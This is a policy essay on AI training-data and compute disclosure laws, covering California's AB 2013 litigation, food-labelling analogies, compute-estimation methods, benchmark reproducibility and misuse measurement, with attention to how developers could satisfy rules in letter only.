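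Bernal was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He concluded that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, though it had "a distinct possibility" of doing so. Further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law requires more disclosure than necessary. Asking for ranges or aggregated information could help a state defend such a law, because it would require less disclosure.

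xAI also called the law unconstitutionally vague, partly because it doesn't define "dataset" or say how detailed a summary must be. Bernal was unpersuaded, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint. But this argument sits awkwardly beside the company's other objections. A statute that fixed the unit and the precision would tell xAI exactly how much it had to reveal, and how much it could keep secret.

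The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The law remains in force, and the district court has paused its proceedings. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, sides with California in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give people accurate information about products. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so the constitutional questions will remain open even if California wins.

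At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. AB 2013 makes that hard to answer because its list of twelve topics that summaries must include is open-ended. A closed list, with a stated range for each figure, would have let the lawyer answer more clearly.

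## The case that more detail alone does not help

xAI's complaint against AB 2013 also objected that the law doesn't make clear how its summaries would help consumers, so the main beneficiaries would be competitors. Shen and colleagues want more transparency, but they too doubt that such disclosures will achieve what legislators hope. They argued in January 2026 that laws on data disclosure tend to fail at three points:

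- The information doesn't serve the stated aim (the specification gap).
- Nobody checks whether it is true (the enforcement gap).
- Nothing changes because of it (the impact gap).

A law that made Alder report the size of its training data to four significant figures instead of two would not close any of these gaps. The novelist would still have to take Alder's word for the figure. Even if she learned her book was in the data, she might find that every good model had trained on much the same data.

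### Five levels of access to training data

Shen and colleagues sort data disclosures by what the developer provides:

| Level | What the developer provides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A description of the data | Size, types of source, filtering, whether the data include personal information |
| 1b | A description of the supply chain | Who collected or sold the data, licences, consent, the pay of data workers |
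| 2a | Yes-or-no answers about particular items | Whether the data include a given book or web page |
| 2b | Part of the data | A random sample, or the prompts that generated synthetic data |
| 2c | All of the data | Everything the developer used to train, validate and test the model |

AB 2013 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models mostly require descriptions, which are not enough for some of legislators' stated aims. A woman who once wrote about her illness on a public forum might want to know whether Alder trained on her posts. AB 2013 requires Alder to disclose whether its datasets include personal information. Any large collection of web pages probably does, so she couldn't learn from a "yes" whether her own posts were included. A more detailed description, such as "3% of the text comes from forums", wouldn't help either. She needs to be able to ask about her posts and get an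 answer, and Shen and colleagues found no policy that required developers to offer this.

Queries cost money to provide and could reveal how a developer builds its datasets. Someone also has to define what counts as a match. If Alder deleted the woman's name from her post, or collected a copy from another site, it could honestly answer either yes or no.

A hospital might want to know whether Birch's data represent its patients. A list of sources can show that Birch collected data from many places, but not how often patients like the hospital's appear. To find that out, an auditor would need a large random sample or the whole dataset. Even then, the balance of the data may not predict how well the model works for minorities, because developers can give some examples extra weight in training. If the hospital mainly cares about how well the model works for its patients, it would probably do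 better to test the model.

These two cases are not typical, since ten of the 14 aims that Shen and colleagues consider need only a description. For example, a customer who wants to avoid models built with badly paid labour needs to know what the workers earned, but doesn't need to see the data they produced. For most of those ten aims, the harder problem is checking the description, which often takes access to the data or the developer's code, or a complaint from a worker or supplier who knows the facts. A law could therefore require developers to give the public a description and give an inspector the access needed to check it.

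The history of AB 2013 shows how a bill's requirements can weaken while its supporters' aims stay the same. Supporters of the bill, introduced in January 2024, wanted Californians to be able to make informed choices about AI products. The California Labor Federation wanted workers to know what data was used to develop systems that might assess them. Industry groups objected that the bill threatened trade secrets and used vague terms. Legislators then reduced "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points in general ranges, which made the disclosures less useful for these purposes.

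### What inspectors found on food labels

American food labels are the main example that Shen and colleagues give of weak enforcement, and the figure that 48% of products misstated their vitamin content needs some context. It comes from tests that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran on 300 randomly chosen products in 1994. GAO's *Food Labeling* (2008), by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the fuller results:

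| | 1994 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| All nutrient values within the allowed range | 87% | 91% |
| Samples outside the range for vitamin A | 48% | 47% |
| Samples outside the range for vitamin C | 48% | 12% |
| Samples outside the range for iron | 32% | 31% |

Most of the label values were accurate, and the vitamin C figures improved sharply in two years. The FDA thought the lack of a standard laboratory method might explain some of the vitamin A errors.

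The FDA's later record is stronger evidence of an enforcement gap. As of 2008, the agency had done no random sampling since the 1990s and had no plans to resume. Between 2001 and 2007, the number of American food firms it oversaw grew from about 51,000 to more than 65,000, while the number it inspected each year fell from 14,721 to 14,566. The agency couldn't give GAO its 2007 test results because the person who analysed them had retired.

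According to FoodIngredientsFirst's *FDA Misleads Congress on Agency Efforts to Halt Deceptive Food Labeling* (2006), a consumer group also accused the FDA of overstating its checks. The group said inspectors who reviewed 28,000 labels had checked only that each had a nutrition panel and had not tested whether the numbers were right. An AI regulator could easily do the same by checking only which fields of a form a developer had filled in.

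The FDA obtained only two injunctions over food labels in the ten years to 2007, one of them against a bakery with a 20-year record of breaking the rules. The agency also had 21 products seized, sent hundreds of warning letters and turned away about 2,500 lines of imported food a year for labelling violations. GAO still concluded that the FDA had little assurance that companies were complying.

Training data would be harder to police. An FDA inspector can buy a box of cereal and send it to a laboratory, but Alder keeps its training data on its own servers, and few government agencies have the staff to examine the data. AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it. Private citizens could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, but Shen and colleagues think a novelist would have to show that she lost money because Alder failed to disclose its use of her book. Losing money because Alder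 copied the book might not be enough. If she won, she could get a court order or restitution, but no civil penalties.

Food companies can at least challenge each other's claims. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, to sue Coca-Cola over the labelling of a rival drink. AI developers have the expertise to challenge each other in a similar way, but they may hesitate if a lawsuit would lead to questions about their own data.

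Shen and colleagues recommend that a disclosure law name one responsible agency, fund it properly and scale penalties to the violation. They also advise against requiring disclosures that nobody can verify, unless the law creates a way to verify them.

### Keeping to the wording

Once a rule attaches consequences to a particular item, companies can look for the easiest way to satisfy it, and sometimes the rule itself provides one. The FDA requires labels to state the amount of trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, but lets companies write "zero" when a serving contains less than half a gram. The Regulatory Review's *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law* (2015) summarises a critique by the law professor Lisa Heinzerling, who notes that the agency acknowledged that smaller amounts could be harmful. Someone who eats three servings with 0.4 grams each has eaten 1.2 grams from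 a packet marked zero. The FDA defends the threshold by saying that smaller amounts are hard to detect.

Developers could also exploit cut-offs for training data. If a rule let them leave out any source that supplied less than 1% of the data, Alder could split a collection that supplied 3% into five equal parts and list none of them. Regulators would have to define "source" as carefully as they set the cut-off.

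Sesame labelling is a more troubling case because many of the companies involved told the truth. Since January 2023, American food companies have had to label sesame as an allergen. If they don't list it, they must keep it from getting into the food by accident. The Los Angeles Times article *New label law has unintended effect* (2022) reports that many bakers found it cheaper to add sesame and declare it than to clean it off their equipment. Olive Garden added a little sesame flour to its breadsticks, and a bakery that supplied schools across the Midwest added some to its bread. People with sesame allergies ended up with fewer foods they could eat. The FDA said it "does not support" the practice, but it was legal.

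Other products carried a sesame warning but contained no sesame. In June 2024 the FDA announced that it had warned Bimbo Bakeries, which makes Sara Lee bread, for listing sesame and nuts that weren't in its recipes (FDA, 2024). ABC News' *Bakery that makes Sara Lee and Entenmann's pushes back* reports that the company resisted.

These companies had an unusual incentive, since keeping sesame out was expensive and most customers didn't mind its presence. AI developers have a similar incentive with copyright. Proving that trillions of tokens contain no protected work would be close to impossible, while admitting that they might contain some does a developer little harm if every competitor admits it too. Google's statement under AB 2013, which covers all its generative AI services, reads in part: "Datasets may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". The same is probably true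 of the training data for every large model, so the statement gives the novelist no reason to suspect Google more than any other developer.

Technical measures can be gamed too. If a rule measures train-test overlap by matching strings of words, Birch could train its model on test questions that another model has paraphrased and truthfully report zero overlap. Shen and colleagues warn that developers could evade any disclosure rule that depends on matching exact strings. They expect that regulators will have to revise their rules as such tactics appear, which is another reason to keep technical definitions out of statutes.

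### Borrowers and their forms

Even an accurate form may not help if people don't understand it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many Americans took out mortgages believing the rates were fixed, when the low initial rates could rise sharply. The government responded with a clearer disclosure form, in use from 2010. *Ineffective in Any Form* (Stark, Choplin and LeBoeuf, 2013) tested the form on undergraduates by tracking their eyes as they read.

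The experimenters told each student either the loan's starting interest rate or its starting monthly payment, without mentioning that it was temporary. One group then read the older forms, another read the new form, and a third read the new form while the experimenter tried to chat with them, as a mortgage broker might. Students earned a dollar for each loan term they remembered.

| | Older forms | New form | New form with conversation |
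|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 50 | 48 | 42 |
| Looked only at information that confirmed what they had heard | 31% | 19% | 45% |
| Remembered the maximum interest rate | Not on the forms | 38% | 12% |
| Negative comments, as a share of all comments on the loan | 29% | 64% | 29% |

The new form seems to have helped. Students who read it without conversation made far more negative comments about a risky loan, although the drop from 31% to 19% was not statistically significant. Conversation erased most of the benefit. Even without conversation, fewer than four in ten students remembered the highest rate they might have to pay, and the groups gave the loan similar scores overall. Students evaluating an imaginary loan may also take less care than people buying a house. The researchers recommend counselling for borrowers who fail a test of financial literacy.

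Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider draw a much broader conclusion from failures like these. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed". As part of their case, the pair counted 49 separate disclosure documents in a typical home loan, Ryan Bubb notes in *Tmi?*, a review of their book. Bubb himself thinks much about disclosure remains unknown. The mortgage experiments fit that view better than Ben-Shahar's, because changing the form changed what readers noticed.

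Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, urge policymakers to ask which problems need substantive regulation instead of disclosure. This is good advice for some AI rules. If legislators want developers to respect a publisher's request not to train on its books, they can require that directly. Disclosure would then help inspectors find violations, and novelists wouldn't have to read it themselves.

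Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil reached a less sweeping conclusion in their book, after studying 18 transparency policies. As Shen and colleagues summarise it, disclosures often fail because the information is poor or the rules have loopholes. Disclosures work when readers use the information to make different choices and companies change their behaviour in response. For foundation models, this process can fail because customers lack alternatives. If every model that writes news stories well was trained on copyrighted journalism, a newspaper that objects can't switch to one that wasn't.

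### What different groups want to know

The best recent evidence on what people want from AI transparency is a survey in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, November 2026). It covered 400 people: 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 "builders" who develop AI or put it into products, and 56 policymakers. They rated the importance of 13 kinds of transparency, from source citations to independent audits, and reported whether an AI tool they used provided each one. The researchers also ran a focus group with 20 users.

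All three groups cared most about accuracy and privacy, but they differed greatly in how well current practice served them:

| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current transparency reflects their needs "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of or have used model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

Users mostly wanted help judging the answer they were given. When a chatbot answered a question about headaches, 74% of users put its sources among the three most useful things to see, and only 22% chose information about training data. For the same question, 44% wanted to know the system's limits, compared with 12% for a low-stakes question about the magnetic north pole. When builders had to choose a model for a product, 77% picked at least one item about how developers build and oversee models, up from 56% for the low-stakes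 question.

A perfectly specified indicator for training compute would do little for most chatbot users. They want sources and some sign of how confident the system is, which a developer or business customer has to build into the product. A bank choosing a model is more likely to read technical documentation.

The survey has limits as a guide for regulators. It recorded whether people thought a feature was available, and they may have been wrong. For training data, 112 of the 400 respondents couldn't say. About two-thirds of respondents lived in the United States or South Africa, and the researchers found most of the policymakers through their own contacts. The survey also didn't measure whether getting what people said they wanted improved their decisions.

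Smith and colleagues conclude that no single transparency standard can serve everyone. This is convincing for how developers present information, but less so for how they measure it. Birch could run one standard test, then give a bank the full results and a chatbot user one plain sentence about the subjects on which the model often fails. Smith and colleagues also warn against using their results to justify cutting documentation.

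### What vague duties can't do

Supporters of detailed rules can accept most of this evidence and still argue that vague duties would do worse. The FDA could find errors on food labels only because its rules defined an error. A food violates those rules if it contains over 20% more fat, sugar or calories than its label states, or less than 80% of the stated amount of a naturally occurring nutrient. If a label states 10 grams of fat and a laboratory finds 13, the food is in violation. If the rules only required the label to describe the fat content as "moderate", a laboratory could hardly show that the label was wrong.

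Without a standard, voluntary allergy warnings can be hard to compare or check. *Precautionary labelling of foods for allergen content* reports that 17% of more than 20,000 American supermarket products surveyed carried a warning such as "may contain", in 25 different wordings. A parent can't tell whether "made in the same factory as nuts" means a smaller risk than "may contain nuts", and neither phrase states an amount of allergen that an inspector could test for.

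A well-chosen item can also reward companies for improving. When the FDA proposed trans fat labels in 1999, some of its options would have combined trans fat and saturated fat in one number. Schleifer found that food companies and their suppliers, in their letters to the agency, strongly preferred separate figures. Many were already developing oils to replace trans fat, and a separate line would let customers see the change. The letters suggest that companies care which quantity a rule makes visible, though they don't prove that the label caused the change, since the work had already begun. A developer that pays to license its data might likewise welcome a separate figure for licensed text.

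A disclosure can be useful even if not everyone reads it. Shen and colleagues want rules to serve intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and non-profits, who can turn technical documents into advice. One researcher who understands train-test overlap could warn thousands of customers that a model's high score is unreliable. Heinzerling would give ordinary people a direct role by letting them sue over violations of food law. Federal law now lets only competitors sue.

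Intermediaries need precision more than consumers do. The mismatch between IBM's chip-hours and its training time was visible only because the figures were exact. But a journalist who wants to compare Alder's token count with Birch's also needs both companies to have counted tokens the same way.

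## Whether developers can measure the same things in the same way

Two developers will get the same token count for the same text once a regulator names a tokenizer. Most other quantities are harder to measure consistently. Honest developers can each choose a reasonable way to measure training compute, test results or misuse and get answers that differ by a factor of two, or occasionally ten. They may not even agree on what counts as having trained on the novelist's book.

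### Two estimates of one training run

Developers estimate training compute either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips they used.

The model-based estimate counts the operations needed for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The total of about six operations per parameter for each token gives the formula behind Google's worry about competitors: 6 × parameters × tokens processed.

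The figure of six is approximate, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates emissions from training AI models, gives a typical range of five to eight. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, some measuring software also counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, which would halve the total. A rule can specify in one sentence which figure to use and how to count these operations.

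Mistakes in counting tokens or parameters can cause much larger errors. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters that was trained on 61 billion tokens of data 164 times over. It processed about 10 trillion tokens, so its training took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer that counted only the 61 billion tokens in the dataset would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation should use the number of parameters active for each token, not the total.

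The chip-based estimate uses a different formula:

> training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

The two methods can be compared using EngGPT2, a mixture-of-experts model from the Italian company Engineering Group. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) gives a chip-based estimate for the model's main training stage and the figures needed for the other method.

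| | From the model | From the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 3 billion active parameters; 2.5 trillion tokens | 235,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips; a peak of 312 trillion operations per second; 21% utilisation |
| Calculation | 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (2.5 × 10¹²) | 235,000 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.21 |
| Result | 4.5 × 10²² FLOP | 5.5 × 10²² FLOP |

The chip-based figure is 23% higher. The two figures would match if utilisation had been 17%, and a gap of that size is easy to explain. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% during steady training but 18% once the slow periods after restarts are included. A developer that multiplied all its chip-hours by the 21% figure would overstate its compute by a sixth.

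If the developer had mistakenly used EngGPT2's total of 16 billion parameters, the model-based estimate would have been 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is above the Commission's indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP for a general-purpose model, but both correct estimates are below it.

In an expert study for the Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues suggest that regulators check a developer's declared compute by comparing the two estimates. The check is sensible, but the estimates are often less independent than they look. Engineers commonly calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by six times the number of parameters and dividing by the chips' peak speed, the method given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Putting that utilisation into the chip formula gives back the model formula. A better check would be to get the chip-hours from the company that rented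 out the chips, work out the utilisation implied by the developer's declared compute, and ask whether it is plausible.

### When utilisation is a guess

Plausible utilisation figures vary widely. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). That is about double the figures for Beam and EngGPT2. An outsider who knows only the chip-hours has to guess the utilisation.

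A guess about chip utilisation can change how a model is regulated. Apertus, an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (2025) puts its training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its main run at about 6 million chip-hours. If the chips had a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the usual figure for that generation of Nvidia hardware, utilisation was about 32%. Someone who estimated compute from the chip-hours and assumed 50% utilisation would get 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP and conclude that Apertus was above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

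The Commission assumes 50% utilization in its own examples. One is an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, for which the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the model-based formula, a model that small would need to process about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3 models were trained on. The description fits Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, for which *ÜberWeb* (2026) calculates 5.4 × 10²² FLOP with the model-based formula. If it is the same model, the Commission's two approved methods differ by a factor of twelve and put it on opposite sides of the 10²³ threshold. Meta may have spent many of those chip-hours on work that the model-based formula doesn't cover, but the 50% is probably also too high.

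Measuring utilisation doesn't always solve the problem. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a model for legal work, applies the Commission's chip-based method stage by stage and estimates 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the larger of its two versions. Assuming 30% utilisation at every stage would have given less than half that figure. Most of the difference comes from one stage with a stated utilisation of 85%, twice what Meta achieved. That figure may be right, but it is high enough that a regulator should ask whether the engineers measured useful arithmetic or only how busy the chips were. The engineers also measured utilisation on the smaller version and applied the results to the larger one.

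### What the EU counts, and what the industry counts

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer assessing whether a model poses systemic risk should count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The developer can leave out compute used for safety tests, for research that helped only by teaching its staff something, and for operations that a chip repeats to save memory.

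The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, has its own method. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* agrees with the Commission on some points, such as counting every operation equally, however many digits it uses. The two differ on others:

| | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded versions of a model | Excluded if they helped only through lessons for staff | Excluded |
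| Unpublished synthetic data | Included, even samples that the developer threw away | Not mentioned |
| Separately trained models that one system uses together | No specific rule | Counted separately |
| Chip-based estimate | Peak speed multiplied by utilisation | Peak speed, without utilisation |
| Tolerance | An overall error of 30% | Simplifications that change the total by less than 5% |

Using peak speed without adjusting for utilisation always overstates compute. For Apertus it would give about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the developers' own figure. The Forum accepts this method for initial assessments and prefers the model-based formula when precision matters. The method is reasonable for checking whether a model is near a threshold, but a regulator shouldn't list the resulting figure beside one that allows for utilisation.

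The Forum's 5% limit applies only to error from simplifications, such as ignoring minor parts of the model, and not to the total error, so it isn't necessarily stricter than the Commission's 30%.

The Commission allows a generous margin of error, 30% of whatever the developer reports, in the developer's best judgement. Suppose Alder and Birch each trained a model with exactly 10²⁵ FLOP. Alder could report 7.7 × 10²⁴ and Birch 1.4 × 10²⁵, and both would be within the margin. The Commission designed the margin for deciding whether a model crosses a threshold, sometimes before training has finished, and it expects developers to document their assumptions. But the Model Documentation Form asks for compute to two significant figures, and the second digit means very little with a 30% error, because a reported 2.4 × 10²⁵ could be anything from 1.7 to 3.1 × 10²⁵.

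### Synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning

Deciding which work to count in the total matters more than these disputes over arithmetic. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU negotiated the AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. Developers now use much more compute on other methods than they did then, and each method makes it harder to decide what to count.

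Synthetic data is the clearest case because the Commission has a rule for it. If a developer generates 100 samples, keeps the best ten and doesn't publish them, it must count the compute for all 100. Epoch AI estimates that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took the equivalent of about 25% of its pre-training compute. But Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate data for phi-4, and a company that buys text from another company's model usually doesn't know how many parameters that model has. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an academic study with an unusually full account of its compute, lists about 3,500 chip-hours for data its researchers generated themselves and about $2,800 for data they generated with closed models. The dollar figure can't be converted to FLOP without the seller's help.

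The Commission's exemption for published synthetic data is also odd. If Birch generates a trillion tokens and posts them online, it can leave out the compute used to generate them, although the data improve its model as much as they would have if kept private. The Commission exempts such data because it may be impossible to tell them apart from the rest of the public web.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for 3% of the compute. The Commission lets developers leave the compute that trained the teacher out of the student's total. Counting it would be unfair to a developer with one large teacher and ten students, since the same compute would appear in ten totals. But without it, two models with similar abilities can have very different figures. The exemption also doesn't mention the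 compute the teacher uses while the student learns from it, which the general rule seems to include.

Reinforcement learning has a similar gap. The model writes many answers to a question, and training makes the better ones more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about ten operations per parameter for each token of those answers: two to write it, two to check it against an earlier copy of the model, and six to update the parameters. A developer that used the standard formula would count only the six operations for updating.

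Another model often grades the answers. The Commission exempts the compute used to train the grader but has no explicit rule about the compute used to run it. Thomson's developers counted the running compute, which was about 6% of their total. They did not count the training of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the open model they started from, although the guidelines include the compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds on. That omission probably matters far more, because even Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-8B took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the standard formula, almost four times Thomson's reported total.

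Reinforcement learning is also the hardest stage to measure from chip usage. In one such stage, Thomson's utilisation was 35%, plus or minus 16.5 points, a relative error of 47%. That is well outside the Commission's margin, though the stage accounted for less than a tenth of the total compute. Across both stages, reinforcement learning and its grading took 44% of the compute that Thomson's developers reported. As other developers shift more compute to reinforcement learning, more of each total will come from work that the standard formula undercounts.

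Erben and colleagues recommend counting everything that directly changes the parameters and allowing only specific exceptions. They also warn that any definition gives developers a reason to move compute into whatever it leaves out.

### The same model with different scores

Test scores look more exact than compute estimates because they come with a decimal point. In Google's 2023 comparison on MMLU, Gemini's 90.0% and GPT-4's 86.4% came from different methods. Google's technical report also gave results for both models under each method:

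| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, then one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, 32 attempts per question | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Either row is a fair comparison, and each has a different winner.

Scores also depend on the software used to run a test. In 2023 Hugging Face, which hosts open models, ran MMLU on Meta's LLaMA 65B with three different programs. The model scored about 64% with two of them and 49% with the third, partly because the programs used different methods to identify the model's answer. One used the letter, A to D, that the model was most likely to give, while another compared the probabilities of the full answers. Another model, Falcon 40B, scored higher than LLaMA with the third program and lower with the other two.

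Newer models have another setting, which controls whether the model "thinks" at length before it answers. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on the successor to the Swiss model, reports results both ways. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 41.2% on the mathematics test MATH with thinking off and 57.3% with it on. But the 70-billion-parameter version's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 32.1% to 30.1% with thinking on. Scores on AIME, a short mathematics competition, vary so much between runs that the developers averaged eight runs.

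Even a careful report can contain two scores for what appears to be the same model on the same test. *Apertus 1.5* lists the finished 8-billion-parameter model at 68.8% on HumanEval, a programming test, in the table that compares it with rivals, and at 85.5% in the table that follows its progress through training. Both scores were measured with thinking turned off. The lower score counts only the model's first attempt at each problem, and the higher one probably used a more lenient rule. A law that required "the model's HumanEval score" would let developers choose which score to report.

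Some tests use another company's model as a judge. The Apertus team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3-mini to grade conversation, and left one set of scores out of its release tables because the judge was unavailable. A developer that reports a judged score needs to name the exact version of the judge, but outsiders can repeat the test only while that version remains available.

A regulator could deal with most of this by prescribing the prompt, the number of attempts, the software and the thinking setting. But one prescribed setup may suit some models better than others. Ciarfaglia and colleagues offer a good compromise. They tested EngGPT2 and its rivals with identical settings, then retested rivals with their developers' recommended settings where those existed. Readers can use the identical settings to compare models and the recommended ones to see what each model can do at its best.

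### Worn-out tests

A standard setup doesn't help much if developers have built their models around the test. Apertus 1.5 provides some evidence of how large this effect can be, because its developers set aside six tests that they never consulted when choosing between versions. Between the first and last stages of post-training, average scores rose as follows:

| Model | 37 tests that guided development | Six tests set aside |
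|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 70 billion parameters | 9.0 points | 3.2 points |

The gains were more than twice as large on the tests that guided development as on the others. The two groups of tests cover different subjects, so this doesn't prove that the developers tuned their model to the tests, but it is a good reason to ask which tests a developer used during development. Few developers publish a comparison like this.

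Tests also become less useful when models answer nearly every question correctly. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best systems, and loses value as training data come to include it. Easy questions lose value for both reasons, since models master them first and copies are more likely to be online. The useful part of an older test is therefore a small set of hard questions, which are expensive to replace because few people can write them. The paper is mostly theoretical, and its data on what experts cost come from a single company, but the theory fits the history it describes. For example, models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a language test that replaced an easier one, within 18 months.

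Developers need a separate method for measuring train-test overlap. Suppose Alder's model scores 80% on a test of 1,000 questions, and 200 of them were in its training data. If it got 95% of those right, it scored only about 76% on the other 800. Both the overlap and the score on those 800 would be useful to a customer. To measure the overlap, Alder has to choose how long a matching passage must be to count. If it counts any eight matching words in a row, it will flag questions that merely share a common phrase with a web page, and if it requires 50, it will miss short questions.

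Esposito and Zhang argue that publishing a test's questions damages it, while publishing how its organisers write and score them makes it more trustworthy. This conflicts with the usual idea of reproducibility, in which anyone can download the questions and run them. Thomson's developers built 20 private tests, with more than 11,000 items from specialists, partly because public tests leak into training data. Outsiders can't repeat those tests, and the company that wrote them also sells the model. A regulator that wants comparable scores on a fresh test would probably have to keep the questions secret and have an independent body run them on every model.

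### Counting misuse that nobody detected

Alder detects 50,000 violations a month and Birch detects 5,000. Their users behave in the same way, so the difference reflects how hard each company looks for violations. Reviewing a random sample of conversations gives an estimate of each company's total violations.

Suppose each company handles 100 million conversations a month. Reviewers read 10,000 of Alder's, chosen at random, and find 40 violations:

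> estimated share = 40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.40%
>
> margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.004 × 0.996 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.12 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.28% to 0.52%. For Alder, that is between about 280,000 and 520,000 violations a month, with a best estimate of 400,000. If the reviewers repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true share.

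Alder's filters therefore caught about one violation in eight, assuming that all 50,000 were genuine. Birch's caught about one in 80. If Alder installed filters that caught half of all violations, its reported number would rise from 50,000 to 200,000, even though people used the model in the same way. A law that required Alder to report only the number of violations it detected would give it a reason not to install better filters.

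Reviewers' mistakes matter when violations are rare. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 1,000, they will add about ten false violations to the 40 real ones, making the estimate a quarter too high. A developer should therefore have a second group of people check some of the decisions and report the error rate. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, 19 large platforms have already published error rates for their moderation, in the first round of reports. Bommasani and colleagues also found in those reports that X had more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English and at most two each for several other languages, including Dutch and Polish. With that staffing, an estimate for Polish conversations would be much less reliable than one for English.

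Random sampling works poorly for the rarest and most dangerous uses. If one conversation in a million involves a serious attempt to make a biological weapon, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none. Finding none in 10,000 shows only that such attempts probably make up less than 0.03% of conversations, which for Alder could still mean nearly 30,000 conversations. Reviewers can do better by reading a larger share of the conversations that look suspicious and adjusting for this when they calculate the total, but an attempt that looks completely innocent will still be hard to find. For harms like these, a description of each confirmed case is probably more useful than a rate.

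The rates are comparable only if both companies count the same things. Alder may ban political campaigning that Birch allows, and one may count conversations while the other counts users' accounts. A regulator could define a few categories itself, though an American state that did so for contested subjects would risk the objection that defeated California's content moderation law. Sampling also means people read private conversations, and it doesn't work for copies of an open-weight model that run on other people's computers.

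### What it means to train on a book

The novelist's question is harder to answer than it sounds. Suppose Alder never downloaded her novel, but Alder's web data include a review that quotes 60 consecutive words from the book and a fan site that copied out a chapter and changed the characters' names.

| What she asks | Alder's honest answer |
|---|---|
| Do the data include the whole book? | No |
| Do they include any 50 consecutive words of it? | Yes, in the review |
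| Do they include any 100 consecutive words of it? | No |
| Do they include a chapter, allowing for small changes? | Yes, on the fan site |

Shen and colleagues note that whether a yes-or-no answer is feasible depends on how long and how distinctive the text is. A short minimum length catches common phrases such as "for the first time in a long time", which is eight words long and must appear in thousands of novels. Raising the minimum too far would miss the fan site, the copy she would most want to know about.

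She might try to settle the matter by checking whether the model can finish a paragraph when given the start. A failure wouldn't prove much, because models don't reproduce everything they have trained on. A success isn't conclusive either. Ken Liu, a co-author of Shen's paper, tested this with other researchers in 2025. They found passages that a model could complete word for word, removed them from the training data and trained the model again from scratch. The new model could still complete many of them, because the data contained near-copies and shorter fragments that it could piece together. The researchers also built training sets that taught a model to complete a chosen text that the sets did not contain. A developer could use that method to teach a model the text of a book without including the book in the training data, then truthfully answer no when asked whether the model had trained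 on it.

A test of the finished model therefore can't replace a search of the data. The search needs a definition that specifies how long a match must be, which small changes to ignore, and whether to search everything the developer collected or only what it trained on. The definition also has to address distillation, since Birch could learn the novel's plot and style from another model's output without possessing any of its pages, and even the best search can miss that influence.

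A better reply than yes or no would give the length of the longest matching passage, the share of the book that appears in matches of at least 50 words, and where Alder found the matches. The novelist could then tell a quotation in a review from a pirated copy. The figures would still depend on the matching rule, but she would know enough to decide whether to ask for more.

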